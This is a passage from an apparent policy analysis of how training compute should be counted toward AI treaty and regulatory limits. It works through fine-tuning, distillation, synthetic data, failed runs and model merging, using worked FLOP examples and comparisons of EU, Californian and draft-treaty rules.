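SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, has no separate threshold for fine-tuning. Its single total includes a developer's later modifications, so repeated updates by one company all count. The law is less clear about a company that lightly fine-tunes another developer's model. Read literally, it might count all of the original training compute toward that company's total, which SB 1047's second threshold would have prevented. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, also had no separate threshold for fine-tuning.

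The table applies the rules to the example model. For the EU and SB 1047, it assumes another company does the extra training. It applies SB 1047's 30% to a lower limit of 10^24.

| Rule | One stage of reinforcement learning, 1.92×10^23 | Twelve updates of 9×10^22 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime count, limit 10^24 | Breach | Breach at the first update |
| Scher and colleagues, 10^23 per post-training run | Breach, but lawful as two runs | Lawful, because the runs are not added |
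| EU test, original compute known (3.2×10^23) | Not a provider | Provider at the fourth update if they are added, otherwise never |
| EU test, original compute unknown (3.3×10^22) | Provider | Provider at the first update |
| SB 1047, scaled (3×10^23) | Original developer stays responsible | New developer at the fourth update if they are added, otherwise never |

### Training that never stops

All of these rules assume that a modification has a beginning and an end. Erben and colleagues warn that continuous training makes it increasingly unclear what counts as a separate training run. A model might learn a little from its users every day, on the provider's servers or on a customer's laptop, and each day's training would use little compute.

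One response is to measure how far the model has changed. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, another study by outside experts for the Commission's science service, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) accept that no objective point marks when an altered model becomes a different one. They suggest testing the original and the altered model on a range of abilities and adding up the differences. If one update raises the mathematics score by two points and the next raises the coding score by two, the sum is four, whereas the largest single change is still two. The sum therefore reflects small updates as they build up, provided that testers always compare the latest version with the original and that later updates do not undo earlier ones.

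The method suits a regulator who wants to know whether a model needs new paperwork. A developer cannot use it to find out beforehand whether a run is lawful, because there is nothing to test until training is over. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that anyone will soon be able to predict how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model. They list compute as a possible proxy for the change in behaviour, but say that experiments would first have to establish the link for each method of fine-tuning. The one-third test has the same problem, because the Commission expects a third of the compute to bring a significant change but offers no experiment to support this.

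For a prohibition, it seems better to count compute over a period of time than by run. A treaty could limit all training on a model in any twelve months to a total of 10^23. The second of the monthly updates would then exceed the limit, however the developer named or divided them. The developer could still add 10^23 every year, or 10^24 over ten years. A lifetime limit on compute for modifications would prevent this, but the model could not be modified further once it reached that limit.

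### When the modifier does not know the original compute

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can count its parameters, but the architecture estimate also requires the number of training tokens, which can't be determined from the weights. Without that number, someone who modifies the model may be unable to work out what a third of the original compute is, or how close the model already is to a lifetime limit.

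The European Commission provides fallback values for modifiers who cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it. If the original model has systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25, about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. Otherwise it is a third of 10^23, about 3.3×10^22 FLOP. Both are normally lower than a third of the model's actual compute, because most models in each class took more compute than the threshold for that class. A company that knows the example model took 9.6×10^23 FLOP can use up to 3.2×10^23 without becoming a provider, while one that does not know can use only about a tenth of that. The difference gives modifiers a reason to ask for the figure, but it penalises them if the original developer chooses not to disclose it.

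A fixed limit on modifications avoids part of the problem because it can be applied without knowledge of the original run. But if the treaty adds successive modifications together, as it must to stop the twelve updates, each company needs to know what earlier companies did to the same weights. The parties could require every developer to publish its total with the weights, and treat a new model without a declared total as having no allowance left. Older models would have to start from zero on the day the treaty took effect, since many of their developers will never disclose the figures.

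Several companies may also hold the records. Moonshot said, in a statement Willison reproduces, that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, which hosts reinforcement learning for customers. The Commission suggests that control of the weights may be important in deciding who the modifier is. That would identify the responsible company but would not provide the compute figures. To count Composer 2's lifetime compute, an inspector would need the hardware logs from the host, the training plan from Cursor in San Francisco and Kimi K2.5's original compute total from Moonshot in Beijing.

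## Synthetic data and distillation

Cursor built on Moonshot's weights, but a developer can also pass on what one model has learned without sharing any weights. The new model, called the student, trains on material that the older model, called the teacher, generates. Text that the teacher generates is synthetic data. In distillation, the student learns to imitate the teacher's outputs, often the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. These probabilities contain more information than finished text because they also show which other tokens were likely.

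Epoch AI separates three amounts of compute in distillation: training the teacher, running it to produce outputs, and training the student on those outputs. The same categories apply to synthetic text. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token because it needs only the forward pass, while training takes about six. But the teacher is usually larger than the student and may generate far more text than the developer keeps, and both increase the compute used for generation.

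Suppose that a teacher model with 70 billion parameters generated 4 trillion tokens and the developer kept the best quarter, which supplied 1 trillion of the example run's 8 trillion tokens. Generating all 4 trillion took 2 × (7×10^10) × (4×10^12), or 5.6×10^23 FLOP, of which 1.4×10^23 went into the kept text. Training the student still takes 9.6×10^23 FLOP, because 6PD does not depend on where the tokens came from. The run therefore totals 9.6×10^23 FLOP if generation does not count, 1.10×10^24 if only the kept text counts, and 1.52×10^24 if all the generated text counts. Training the teacher on 15 trillion tokens would have taken another 6.3×10^24 FLOP, which would bring the last total to 7.8×10^24, nearly eight times the limit.

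Choosing the best quarter also takes compute, because the model that grades the text has to read it, and reading a token takes about as much compute as writing one. If a second model of 70 billion parameters graded all 4 trillion tokens, it would use 5.6×10^23 FLOP, as much as writing them took.

### How much a student gains

Epoch AI uses DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, to show how much a student model can gain from its teacher. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters, and training it took only 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. A rule that counts only the student's compute would record 3% of the teacher's total for a model almost as good. DistilBERT is tiny by current standards, so the ratio may not hold for large models, but their developers also use distillation. Meta distilled the small and medium Llama 4 models from a larger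 one called Behemoth.

Synthetic text can have a similar effect. Erben and colleagues describe work on GSM8K, a standard test of mathematical reasoning on which developers had previously needed models with about 34 billion parameters to reach 80%. Fine-tuning on high-quality synthetic data raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 45% to 68%, using about 2% as much compute as its original training. A count of the student model's operations would therefore have barely reflected the improvement. However, the gain was in one narrow skill, and small models still seem to reason less flexibly across subjects.

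Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 with OpenAI's GPT-4o took about 25% as much compute as pre-training phi-4. The exact figure is unknown because OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size. Epoch AI also calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case. The same share would add 2.4×10^23 FLOP to the example run, bringing its total to 1.2×10^24 FLOP.

Generated material is becoming harder to recognise as data. For Kimi K2, Moonshot used models to write practice environments, with tools, tasks and rules for marking the results. Developers also use models to filter text or add reasoning steps to a simple problem. A treaty that counted only "synthetic data generation" would leave its parties to argue over whether each of these uses counts.

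### The conflicting rules

The European Commission counts the forward passes that generated synthetic data, including discarded samples, unless the data are publicly accessible. A provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100, because it could not have selected the 10 without the rest. The provider does not have to count the compute used to train the teacher or a reward model, which scores a student's answers during reinforcement learning.

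Erben and colleagues exclude the compute used to generate synthetic text, because any developer could reuse the text. They include the compute used to produce outputs tied to the model being trained, such as a teacher model's probabilities. If the teacher's parameters are frozen, they count only the compute for running it. If the teacher and student train together and each shapes the other, they also count the compute for training the teacher.

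Their rule counts a teacher model's compute when the student learns from its probabilities but not when the student learns from its text, a distinction that is hard to defend. A frozen teacher that reads a fixed text gives the same probabilities whichever student will learn from them, so a developer could store and reuse them. The outputs depend on the student only if the teacher responds to something the student has just written. Their own test, whether an input depends on the student's current state, would therefore exclude much of the distillation they include. The distinction matters because a developer near a limit could switch from probabilities to text and remove the teacher's compute from the count.

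Casper and colleagues also count the teacher's training, because the student could not have been trained without it, but they exempt free resources that others have published. The table applies each rule to the example run. In the last column, the teacher processes 1 trillion tokens of the training text and outputs probabilities for them instead of generating text, which takes 1.4×10^23 FLOP.

| Rule | Private text, 4 trillion tokens written and 1 trillion kept | The same text, published by an unrelated developer | Teacher's probabilities for 1 trillion tokens |
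|---|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 9.6×10^23 | 9.6×10^23 | 9.6×10^23 |
| Erben and colleagues | 9.6×10^23 | 9.6×10^23 | 1.10×10^24 |
| European Commission, cumulative count | 1.52×10^24 | 9.6×10^23 | 1.10×10^24 |
| Casper and colleagues, with the developer's own teacher | 7.8×10^24 | 9.6×10^23 | 7.4×10^24 |

Two of these figures are uncertain. The Commission does not mention a teacher's probabilities, so the 1.10×10^24 in its row is based on its general rule that compute counts if it contributed to capability. In the row for Erben and colleagues, the teacher's 1.4×10^23 is about 13% of the total, below their 20% cut-off for detailed tracking, so in practice it might not appear in the declaration.

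Lawyers already disagree about the EU's position. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) advises that a distilled version of a model above 10^23 FLOP must take the original's compute into account. On that reading, a student model that took 10^22 FLOP to train would still be a general-purpose model if its teacher had taken 10^24. But the Commission's annex leaves a teacher's training out of the update count, which applies below the systemic-risk level, and expressly exempts it from the cumulative count.

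DLA Piper groups distilled models with quantised ones, which store the same weights at lower precision. Its advice makes sense for quantised models, because the original training produced their weights. Some students also start with part of their teacher's weights. The Commission counts the training behind any existing weights a developer builds into a new model, so such a student's total would probably include its teacher's total, despite the exemption for teachers. Two students that learned the same things from the same teacher could then have very different totals if only one started with some of the teacher's weights.

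### How the exemption for teachers arose

The April 2025 consultation draft from the Commission's AI Office, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, contained no such exemption and did not mention distillation or teacher models. It would have counted activities carried out as part of a model's training or "directly feeding into" it, such as synthetic data generation, but not research and test runs from before the main pre-training run. A teacher's outputs feed directly into the student's training, but the teacher's own training is a step further back, so the draft probably excluded that training implicitly.

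The final text replaced that wording with the broader rule about contribution to capability, under which a teacher's training would count if there were no exemption. This may be why the exemption first appears in the final version, but the Commission doesn't explain why it added the exemption. Expert advice may also have played a part, since the Commission says it took account of advice from the pool of experts that produced the study by Erben and colleagues, who count a frozen teacher only for the compute it uses while running.

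The AI Office's earlier rule on generated data made no exception for public data. It allowed reasonable, documented estimates from providers who used someone else's model or bought a finished dataset, since they might not know how many outputs the supplier had discarded. The final annex exempts public data and drops the separate allowance for providers who rely on outside suppliers. These providers can still use any method accurate within 30%, as the general rule permits.

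### Whether anyone can isolate the compute

Microsoft objected to counting any of the compute used to generate synthetic data. In *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, it argued that this compute has no direct connection to the data in the final training mixture. It said that a synthetic dataset is unlikely to be used in full, and that isolating the compute behind the portions that are used is technically infeasible. Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the paper to the German economics ministry on 23 June 2025, according to *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2024), an entry in the Lobbyregister, the German parliament's register of lobbying. A week later, the Commission presented a version of the guidelines to the member states.

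The Commission kept the requirement for private data, and its rule on discarded samples answers much of the objection. Because a provider must count everything the teacher model generated, it doesn't need to know which passages were kept. It needs the teacher's size and the number of tokens generated, and any developer that runs its own teacher can record both. Casper and colleagues would accept a documented estimate where exact figures can't be obtained. Epoch AI made a rough estimate for Microsoft's phi-4 without access to the company's records.

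Microsoft's objection is stronger when a dataset is used to train several models. The Commission's annex does not specify whether the full generation compute counts toward each one. If twenty models use the 4 trillion tokens and the generation compute is divided equally among them, the example run's share is 2.8×10^22 FLOP. Its total is then 9.9×10^23 FLOP, which makes it lawful again. A developer could get that result by training nineteen very small models on the same data. Counting the full 5.6×10^23 FLOP toward every model would prevent this, but it would count the same operations twenty times. For a limit on individual models, that seems the lesser fault, because each model benefits from the whole dataset.

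Counting discarded samples has a weakness too, because the Commission exempts failed data-generation experiments whose results the provider discards. A developer therefore has reason to call the 3 trillion rejected tokens a failed experiment, which would take 4.2×10^23 FLOP off its total.

### The DeepSeek-V3 dispute

DeepSeek-V3's reported cost of under $6 million left out its teacher, R1, so Casper and colleagues conclude that the actual cost was "much greater". The size of the difference depends on what the two models shared. R1 started from V3's base model, so the reported cost already included the teacher's pre-training. It excluded the cost of the further training that turned the base into a reasoning model and of running that model to produce examples.

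The closest guide to the cost of that further training is R1-Zero, a sibling of R1, whose further training used a fifth of the pre-training compute, according to Epoch AI. If cost is proportional to compute, this would add at most about $1.2 million, bringing V3's total to around $7 million. R1 needed some training beyond R1-Zero's, and generating the examples also cost money. Even so, including the teacher alone probably does not make the true cost several times the reported one. Reaching that multiple would require counting the shared base twice or adding the research that came before both models.

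The omission would still matter near a limit, because an extra fifth would put the example run well over it. DeepSeek published its V3 report in 2024 and its R1 report in 2025, so V3's teacher was presumably an earlier, unreleased version of R1. An inspector would also have to establish which version produced the examples and how much training it had received by then.

Epoch AI notes that Meta "codistilled" Llama 4 Maverick, which means that Maverick trained at the same time as the teacher model it learned from. The same forward pass can therefore train the teacher and supply the probabilities from which the student learns. Under the EU's rules, that pass could be exempt as part of the teacher's training or countable as output for the student, and Meta could reasonably argue that it is exempt. A treaty would have to specify which of the two purposes determines whether the pass counts.

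### Data bought through an API

A developer who buys text through an API, a paid connection to a model on someone else's servers, knows how many tokens it received but usually not the size of the model that wrote them. Suppose the developer of the example run bought its 1 trillion synthetic tokens this way and discarded none. If the supplier's model uses 20 billion parameters for each token, generating the text took 4×10^22 FLOP and the run is exactly at the limit. If the model uses more, the run is a breach, but the developer can't check this without a figure that the supplier keeps as a trade secret.

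Casper and colleagues would estimate the compute used to generate purchased data from its market value, but the price also covers the supplier's profit, staff and idle machines. Suppose the supplier charges $1 per million tokens, or $1 million for the whole order. At Heim and Koessler's price of $7 million for 10^25 operations, $1 million would buy 1.4×10^24 FLOP, ten times what a 70-billion-parameter model needs to generate the order. Such an estimate is accurate enough to show that a purchase was large, but not to determine whether the run is 4% under the limit. A better treaty rule would require suppliers to state the compute per token on large orders and set a high default for those who refuse, which would give buyers a reason to choose suppliers who disclose.

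Casper and colleagues count the compute a developer incurs through its purchases, which suggests that queries to a supplier's model count, but they do not say whether any of the compute used to train that model should also count toward the customer's total. A supplier may have thousands of customers, and counting the full 6.3×10^24 against each would make almost any purchase a breach.

### Data published just before use

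The Commission exempts public synthetic data because a provider may not recognise it as synthetic. That reason does not apply when the provider generated the data itself, but the annex does not say who must have published the data or how long before training. Under a literal reading, a developer could post its trillion tokens online the day before training and lower its total from 1.52×10^24 to 9.6×10^23 FLOP.

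Casper and colleagues' exception for a developer's own recent releases would cover this, and also publication by a formal partner, because they treat formal partners as a single developer. Two laboratories with no contract between them could still each publish data that suit the other. A treaty could close more of the gap by counting any data that a developer knows to be synthetic and that appeared after a fixed date, whoever published them. This would be hard to enforce for text gathered from the open web because, as Erben and colleagues point out, auditors have trouble telling whether a dataset contains synthetic text, let alone which model wrote it. A developer that used a named dataset of a trillion tokens could much less plausibly claim not to know that it was synthetic.

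### A teacher in another state

Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, no party to the treaty could lawfully train the teacher model in the example, which took 6.3×10^24 FLOP. The teacher would have to be older than the treaty or come from a state outside it. Many older teachers will be available, because many of the models that Scher and colleagues counted above 10^24 FLOP have published weights. Every party could use them to train students that stay within the limit but are more capable than their own training compute would suggest.

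Adding the teacher's training to the student's total would forbid this, but it would also severely restrict new models. If a lawful teacher took 9×10^23 FLOP, its student could take no more than 10^23, including the compute used to run the teacher. Each generation of models would have to be much smaller than the last. Leaving the teacher's training out, as the Commission does, is easier to administer but lets developers draw on the old models' capabilities indefinitely. A separate cap on how many tokens from models over the limit may go into one student would limit that use more directly, but only for developers who keep honest records of their sources.

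Generating synthetic data in another country is also easier to hide than training a model there. Erben and colleagues note that developers can spread work such as running a finished model over small, scattered sites, whereas they concentrate training in large clusters. The generated text is easy to move, since a trillion tokens at about four characters each take up about four terabytes as plain text and fit on a single hard drive. An inspector in the country where the student model is trained would find a correct log of 9.6×10^23 FLOP and a drive of unknown origin.

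A student model's abilities might reveal that it was distilled. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. This test would flag a well-taught student, but also a model whose developer had found a better algorithm. A flag can justify asking where the training data came from, but it can't show how many operations to count toward the limit. To work that out, the inspector needs the records of how the data was generated, and if the teacher ran in a state outside the treaty, nobody there has a duty to keep them.

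## Failed runs, restarts and experiments

Developers also use a great deal of compute on work that does not become part of the finished model. A training run may go so badly that the developer abandons it and starts over. More often, the developer returns to an earlier checkpoint after a fault and trains again from there, discarding the steps taken since that checkpoint. Before the main run, the developer trains many small models to compare designs and settings. During the main run, the developer may train two versions side by side from the same checkpoint and later drop the weaker one.

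Most accounting rules treat failed runs, restarts and experiments alike as discarded work, and either count all of it or leave it all out. This is too coarse for a treaty limit, because an abandoned run, unlike a single small experiment, can exceed the limit by itself.

### Steps that run twice

The chips in a large run work in step, so one faulty chip can stop them all. The developers of K2, an open model with 65 billion parameters, had hardware problems almost every week on only 480 chips, according to *LLM360 K2* (2025). After each failure, they swapped in a spare machine and relaunched the job from the latest checkpoint. Developers also restart when the model's prediction error jumps or the job hangs, according to *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024).

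If the example run has to repeat 5% of its steps, the total rises from 9.6×10^23 to 1.008×10^24 FLOP, just over the limit, even though the repetition doesn't improve the model. The architecture estimate stays at 9.6×10^23 unless the developer adds the repeated tokens to D, whereas the hardware logs include the repeated steps automatically.

Meta's experience with Llama 3 suggests that interruptions have little effect on a run's FLOP total. The job stopped 466 times during 54 days of pre-training, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Of these stops, 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours on 16,384 chips, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Meta traced about 78% of the unexpected stops to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Even so, it spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training. If that share holds for those 54 days, each stop took up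 less than 17 minutes on average, including the restart. Chips waiting for a restart perform no training operations, so the stops affected the FLOP total even less than they affected the elapsed time.

If the example run used 5,000 A100 chips at 40% utilisation for 18 days, it would fail about 42 times at Meta's rate of unexpected failures per chip. A developer who saves a checkpoint every hour would have to repeat an average of half an hour of training per failure, or 21 hours in all. This would add 4.9% to the run's compute and bring the total to 1.007×10^24 FLOP. With a checkpoint every ten minutes, repeated training would add only 0.8%, for a total of 9.7×10^23 FLOP, so the checkpoint interval can determine whether the run is lawful.

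Good engineering keeps the loss small. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that ByteDance reached 97% effective training time over three months on 9,600 chips. But some faults produce no error message, and engineers notice them only when the prediction error or the corrections to the parameters suddenly grow. By then the fault has spoiled some of the training, so the developer may have to restart from a checkpoint earlier than the last one.

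### How much goes into experiments

Experiments can take far more compute than restarts. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Only 9.6% of that went to the final runs of released models, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). The estimate is rough because it relies on investor documents from September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter, and on assumptions about the size, length and price of runs such as GPT-4.5's.

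Denain and Wu have since added two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs took 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model whose compute they had to guess. Leaving out that model's final run lowers the company's share to about 12%, which is probably too low because the total still includes the research behind the model.

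The remaining spending covers synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models as well as failed work. The shares are in dollars, and research jobs probably get fewer operations per dollar because they leave chips idle more often. If the developer of the example run had OpenAI's ratio and every dollar bought the same number of operations, its project would total 10^25 FLOP, ten times the limit. If research dollars bought half as many operations, the total would be 5.5×10^24. A treaty that counted everything against 10^24 would in effect cap final runs at between 10^23 and 2×10^23 FLOP.

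Newer accounts do not separate training from research any more clearly. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, training, research and internal use took at least an estimated $5.9 billion of the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. The company runs its chips as one shared pool and does not disclose how much goes to each of training and research, so an inspector could not work out a project's total from figures like these.

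### The arguments over discarded work

The argument for excluding discarded work is that it affects the final model only through what people learned from it. The European Commission exempts compute that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans". Erben and colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum also exclude discarded work, because they count only what went into the final parameters.

The spending figures support one argument against counting failed attempts. Denain and Wu observe that a competitor who learns what works from the leading laboratory could replicate its results for a fraction of the cost. If failed attempts counted, the leader's model might have a total of 10^25 FLOP and the competitor's near-identical copy 10^24. That difference would reflect the leader's mistakes rather than any difference in how dangerous the models were.

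Casper and colleagues reply that development is a cycle of training, testing and retraining, and that developers sometimes train several models with different setups and keep the best. The developer can identify the best model only by training them all. The Commission applies this reasoning to discarded synthetic samples, which it counts, but not to discarded runs. A compute limit would also make this approach more attractive, because a developer barred from training a larger model could still train ten models within the limit and keep the best.

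The phrase about human lessons may also become outdated. Developers can let a program read the results of hundreds of trials and choose the settings for the next ones. No human then learns the lesson, although the compute serves the same purpose as before. A provider could argue that the exemption still applies because it was meant to exclude research, but the wording would weaken that argument.

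The argument for excluding compute from the count is persuasive for small experiments, because any later model can use their results. It is much weaker for a full-size run, which produces a large model whether or not the developer wants to keep it.

### A ban on the act of training

The EU can ignore failed runs because its law classifies models rather than training runs. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and a failed run gives the provider nothing to sell. A provider may have to notify the Commission before training is complete, but the notice does no harm if the run then fails.

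A treaty that forbids training above a limit can be breached by a run that fails. In the training article of the draft by Scher and colleagues, each party agrees "to not conduct training runs" above the limit, and the draft's definition of a training run covers any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters. Neither provision requires a finished or released model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.2×10^24 FLOP, finds it disappointing, deletes the weights and then completes the example run from scratch. The finished model's total is 9.6×10^23 FLOP, but the developer breached the treaty when the earlier run passed 10^24, even though it deleted the weights.

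Scher and colleagues have good reason to be this strict. They want to prevent anyone from creating superintelligence by accident, and a run that its developer considers a failure has still produced a model that someone could copy or steal. The case for excluding discarded work is about the successor's capabilities, but a treaty also has to address the risk from the discarded model itself.

The treaty does not have to add the failed run's compute to its successor's total. If the failed run had stopped at 8×10^23 FLOP, both runs would be lawful, although counting by project would give a total of 1.76×10^24 FLOP. Judging each run separately answers much of Casper and colleagues' objection, because nobody could hide a run above the limit by discarding it. But a developer could still train ten lawful models and keep the best, unless inspectors used their discretion to refuse approval.

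Repeated steps belong to the same run, and the draft bases its FLOP measure on "the number of mathematical operations done", so the example run with 5% of its steps repeated would be a breach. The consequences could be serious, because under the draft, unauthorised development above the limits is presumed to be aimed at superintelligence. It is unclear whether that presumption applies to a run that inspectors approved and that went over the limit because chips failed.

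Counting repeated steps puts only a small burden on an honest developer, though it may seem harsh because those steps made the model no more capable. A developer who keeps a running total can leave out the last 67 billion tokens, less than 1% of the data, and finish at the limit. If the treaty exempted repeated steps, inspectors would have to establish why the developer returned to an earlier checkpoint each time. Otherwise, a developer could train on several different batches of data from the same checkpoint, keep the best result and describe the other attempts as recoveries from a fault.

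A dropped branch involves much the same computation as a rollback, except that the two attempts run in parallel instead of one after the other. Suppose the developer splits the example run at some checkpoint, uses 2×10^23 FLOP on a branch and drops it. The total from the original starting point is then 1.16×10^24 FLOP, while the path to the final weights is still 9.6×10^23 FLOP. A treaty that counts rollbacks should count dropped branches too, or developers will run their second attempts in parallel. The draft does not specify whether a branch is part of the same run. Branches that are later combined need a separate rule for counting their compute.

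Small experiments can also cause a breach under the draft, because its definition of a training run includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches", in which a developer trains many models to find the best settings. Suppose a search has 120 trials of 9×10^21 FLOP each. Each trial is below the level at which the developer needs approval, but the whole search takes 1.08×10^24 FLOP. The draft leaves open whether to add the trials together.

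The table shows the totals for the example run after each of these events.

| Event | Final model only, as Erben and colleagues count | Draft by Scher and colleagues | Whole project, as Casper and colleagues count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of steps repeated | 9.6×10^23 | 1.008×10^24, a breach | 1.008×10^24 |
| Earlier run abandoned at 1.2×10^24 | 9.6×10^23 | Earlier run a breach, example run lawful | 2.16×10^24 |
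| Branch of 2×10^23 dropped | 9.6×10^23 | 1.16×10^24 if the branch is part of the run, otherwise 9.6×10^23 | 1.16×10^24 |
| 120 trials of 9×10^21 | 9.6×10^23 | Search a breach if the trials count as one run, example run lawful | 2.04×10^24 |

### When a developer resumes an abandoned run

A developer may find the fault in an abandoned run months later, load an old checkpoint and continue training. Under the European Commission's rule on reused weights, the compute from the earlier training is then added back to the count. It stays excluded if the developer uses only what it learned from the failure and starts again from random weights.

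It is harder to decide how much of the old run's compute should return to the count. Suppose a developer abandons a run at 6×10^23 FLOP, later goes back to a checkpoint saved at 4×10^23 and trains for another 5×10^23. The path to the final weights took 9×10^23 FLOP, which is lawful, but the developer used 1.1×10^24 in total. If compute discarded in a rollback counts within a single run, the higher figure should apply here too. Otherwise a developer could avoid counting a rollback by declaring the run abandoned and resuming it a week later.

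The draft by Scher and colleagues supports at least three answers. If the resumed training continues the old run, the total is 1.1×10^24 and the developer is in breach. If it is a new pre-training run with its own limit, only the new 5×10^23 counts and the project is lawful. If the abandoned run had already completed the model's pre-training, the new work is post-training, and its 5×10^23 is five times the post-training limit. One clause favours the first answer. It requires a party that discovers a run above the limits to halt it, and allows "such a training run" to resume only with approval, which implies that a halted run is still the same run when it resumes. The draft is clearer about a model that a developer created and abandoned before the treaty took effect, because it treats any further training on that model as post-training.

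The best rule is probably to treat a run as resumed as soon as the developer loads any of its weights, however long it has been idle and whatever it is now called. The old compute total would then carry over, including steps the developer has since undone. The same rule should apply after a pause that inspectors order because a model shows worrying abilities.

An inspector can often tell that a supposedly new run is a resumed one. A language model that starts from random weights predicts no better than chance in its first steps, so good predictions at the start of a training log are strong evidence that the developer loaded older weights. The log does not show how much compute went into those weights. Developers would therefore have to record the total compute used so far with every checkpoint they keep, including those from runs they never expect to use again.

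## Models merged from several runs

A developer who trains two branches from one checkpoint can merge them instead of dropping the weaker one. Merging combines their weights into a single model, usually by averaging each parameter, and takes almost no computation. Averaging six copies of the example model takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter per copy, or 2.4×10^11 operations, as many as training it on two tokens. Nearly all the compute behind a merged model therefore went into training its components, and a treaty has to specify how much of that compute counts.

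### Ways to combine models

The mildest form of merging is to average checkpoints from a single run. Late in training, the parameters still shift a little with every batch of data, and averaging evens out these shifts. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical case, in which the language model's developers averaged the last six checkpoints, about 1.6 billion tokens apart, and found the result better than any one of the six. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) also reports consistent gains. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that several such averages involved a trade-off, and the model's developers did not regard merging as a decisive source of capability.

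A developer can also train copies of one base model on different subjects and average them. This works only while the copies stay close to each other. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, started from a model with 7 billion parameters that scored 31.3 across 19 benchmarks. Averaging copies that had received only post-training in their subjects raised the score to 36.9. When the copies had first been trained for longer on large collections of text in their subjects, the merged model scored 6.5.

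Averaging two models normally fails if they started from different random weights, because the same parameter has a different function in each and the average preserves neither function.

A mixture of experts avoids the averaging problem. Each of its layers contains several parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router that chooses which of them process each token. Developers usually train all the experts together, but they can also take them from finished models. *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) trains copies of one model separately, places their blocks side by side in a new model and trains that model further.

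In an ensemble, the models stay separate and the developer combines only their outputs, for example by averaging their predictions for the next token. *MixtureKit* (2025) notes the disadvantage that several models have to run for every answer, whereas a model with averaged weights takes no more compute to run than one of its components.

### Three counting rules

The full-history rule adds up all the training behind every component, counting shared training again for each component that has it. The shared-once rule counts shared training once and adds the training unique to each component. The largest-component rule counts only the component with the highest total. All three rules also add any training done after the merge.

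Suppose a developer trains a base model with 8×10^23 FLOP, makes three copies and trains each on a different subject with another 10^23 FLOP. Each copy has a total of 9×10^23 and is lawful under a limit of 10^24. The developer then merges them. The merged model's total is 2.7×10^24 by the full-history rule, 1.1×10^24 by the shared-once rule and 9×10^23 by the largest-component rule. Even if everyone agrees on the measurements, the merged model breaches the limit under the first two rules and is lawful under the third.

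| Merged model | Full history | Shared once | Largest component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six late checkpoints of the example run | 5.8×10^24 | 9.6×10^23 | 9.6×10^23 |
| Three branches of 10^23 from a base of 8×10^23 | 2.7×10^24 | 1.1×10^24 | 9×10^23 |
| Two unrelated models of 6×10^23 | 1.2×10^24 | 1.2×10^24 | 6×10^23 |
| Ten unrelated models of 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^25 |

The full-history rule is the easiest to reject. It counts the same operations several times, and it would treat checkpoint averaging, a routine last step that needs no extra training, as a sixfold breach. Its one advantage is that an inspector needs only each component's total. The shared-once rule also requires a record of which training the components share, because three models with totals of 9×10^23 operations each might share nearly all of their training or none of it.

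### The EU guidelines and the expert study

The European Commission counts the training compute behind reused weights, including weights that are merged or averaged, but it does not specify whether a shared base counts once or once per component. Counting it once is the more natural reading, since the base was trained only once. Counting only the largest component is hard to reconcile with the Commission's text, because the merged model also contains the smaller components' weights. If every training run behind the three-branch model had used ten times the compute, the total would be 1.1×10^25 FLOP and the EU would presume systemic risk, even though no single component would exceed the threshold.

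Erben and colleagues recommend the shared-once rule for averaged models and the largest-component rule for what they call bootstrapped models, which include mixtures of experts built from finished models. They would count a mixture built from ten models of 10^25 FLOP each as 10^25 FLOP, not 10^26. They reason that such a mixture, like an ensemble, uses abilities its parts already have and does not necessarily create new ones. They admit that a developer could hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. They have seen no evidence that this would become common, and suggest that regulators reconsider if it does.

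The two recommendations are hard to reconcile. Averaging the three branches produces a model that breaches the treaty at 1.1×10^24, but placing their blocks side by side in a mixture produces a lawful one at 9×10^23. The mixture contains more of what each branch learned, so the rule is more lenient toward the stronger model. The study also adds the compute totals of separately trained text and image models that a developer fuses before release. A language model joined to an image model would be counted at the sum of their totals, but two joined language models would be counted at the larger total.

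A prohibition also creates much more scope for hiding compute. A developer could train forty branches of 10^23 FLOP each from the same base, using 4.8×10^24 FLOP in all, and the mixture would still count as 9×10^23. Under a treaty, this would give the developer a model that it could not lawfully have trained in one piece, whereas under a reporting law it would save little more than paperwork.

### Whether adding overstates the gain

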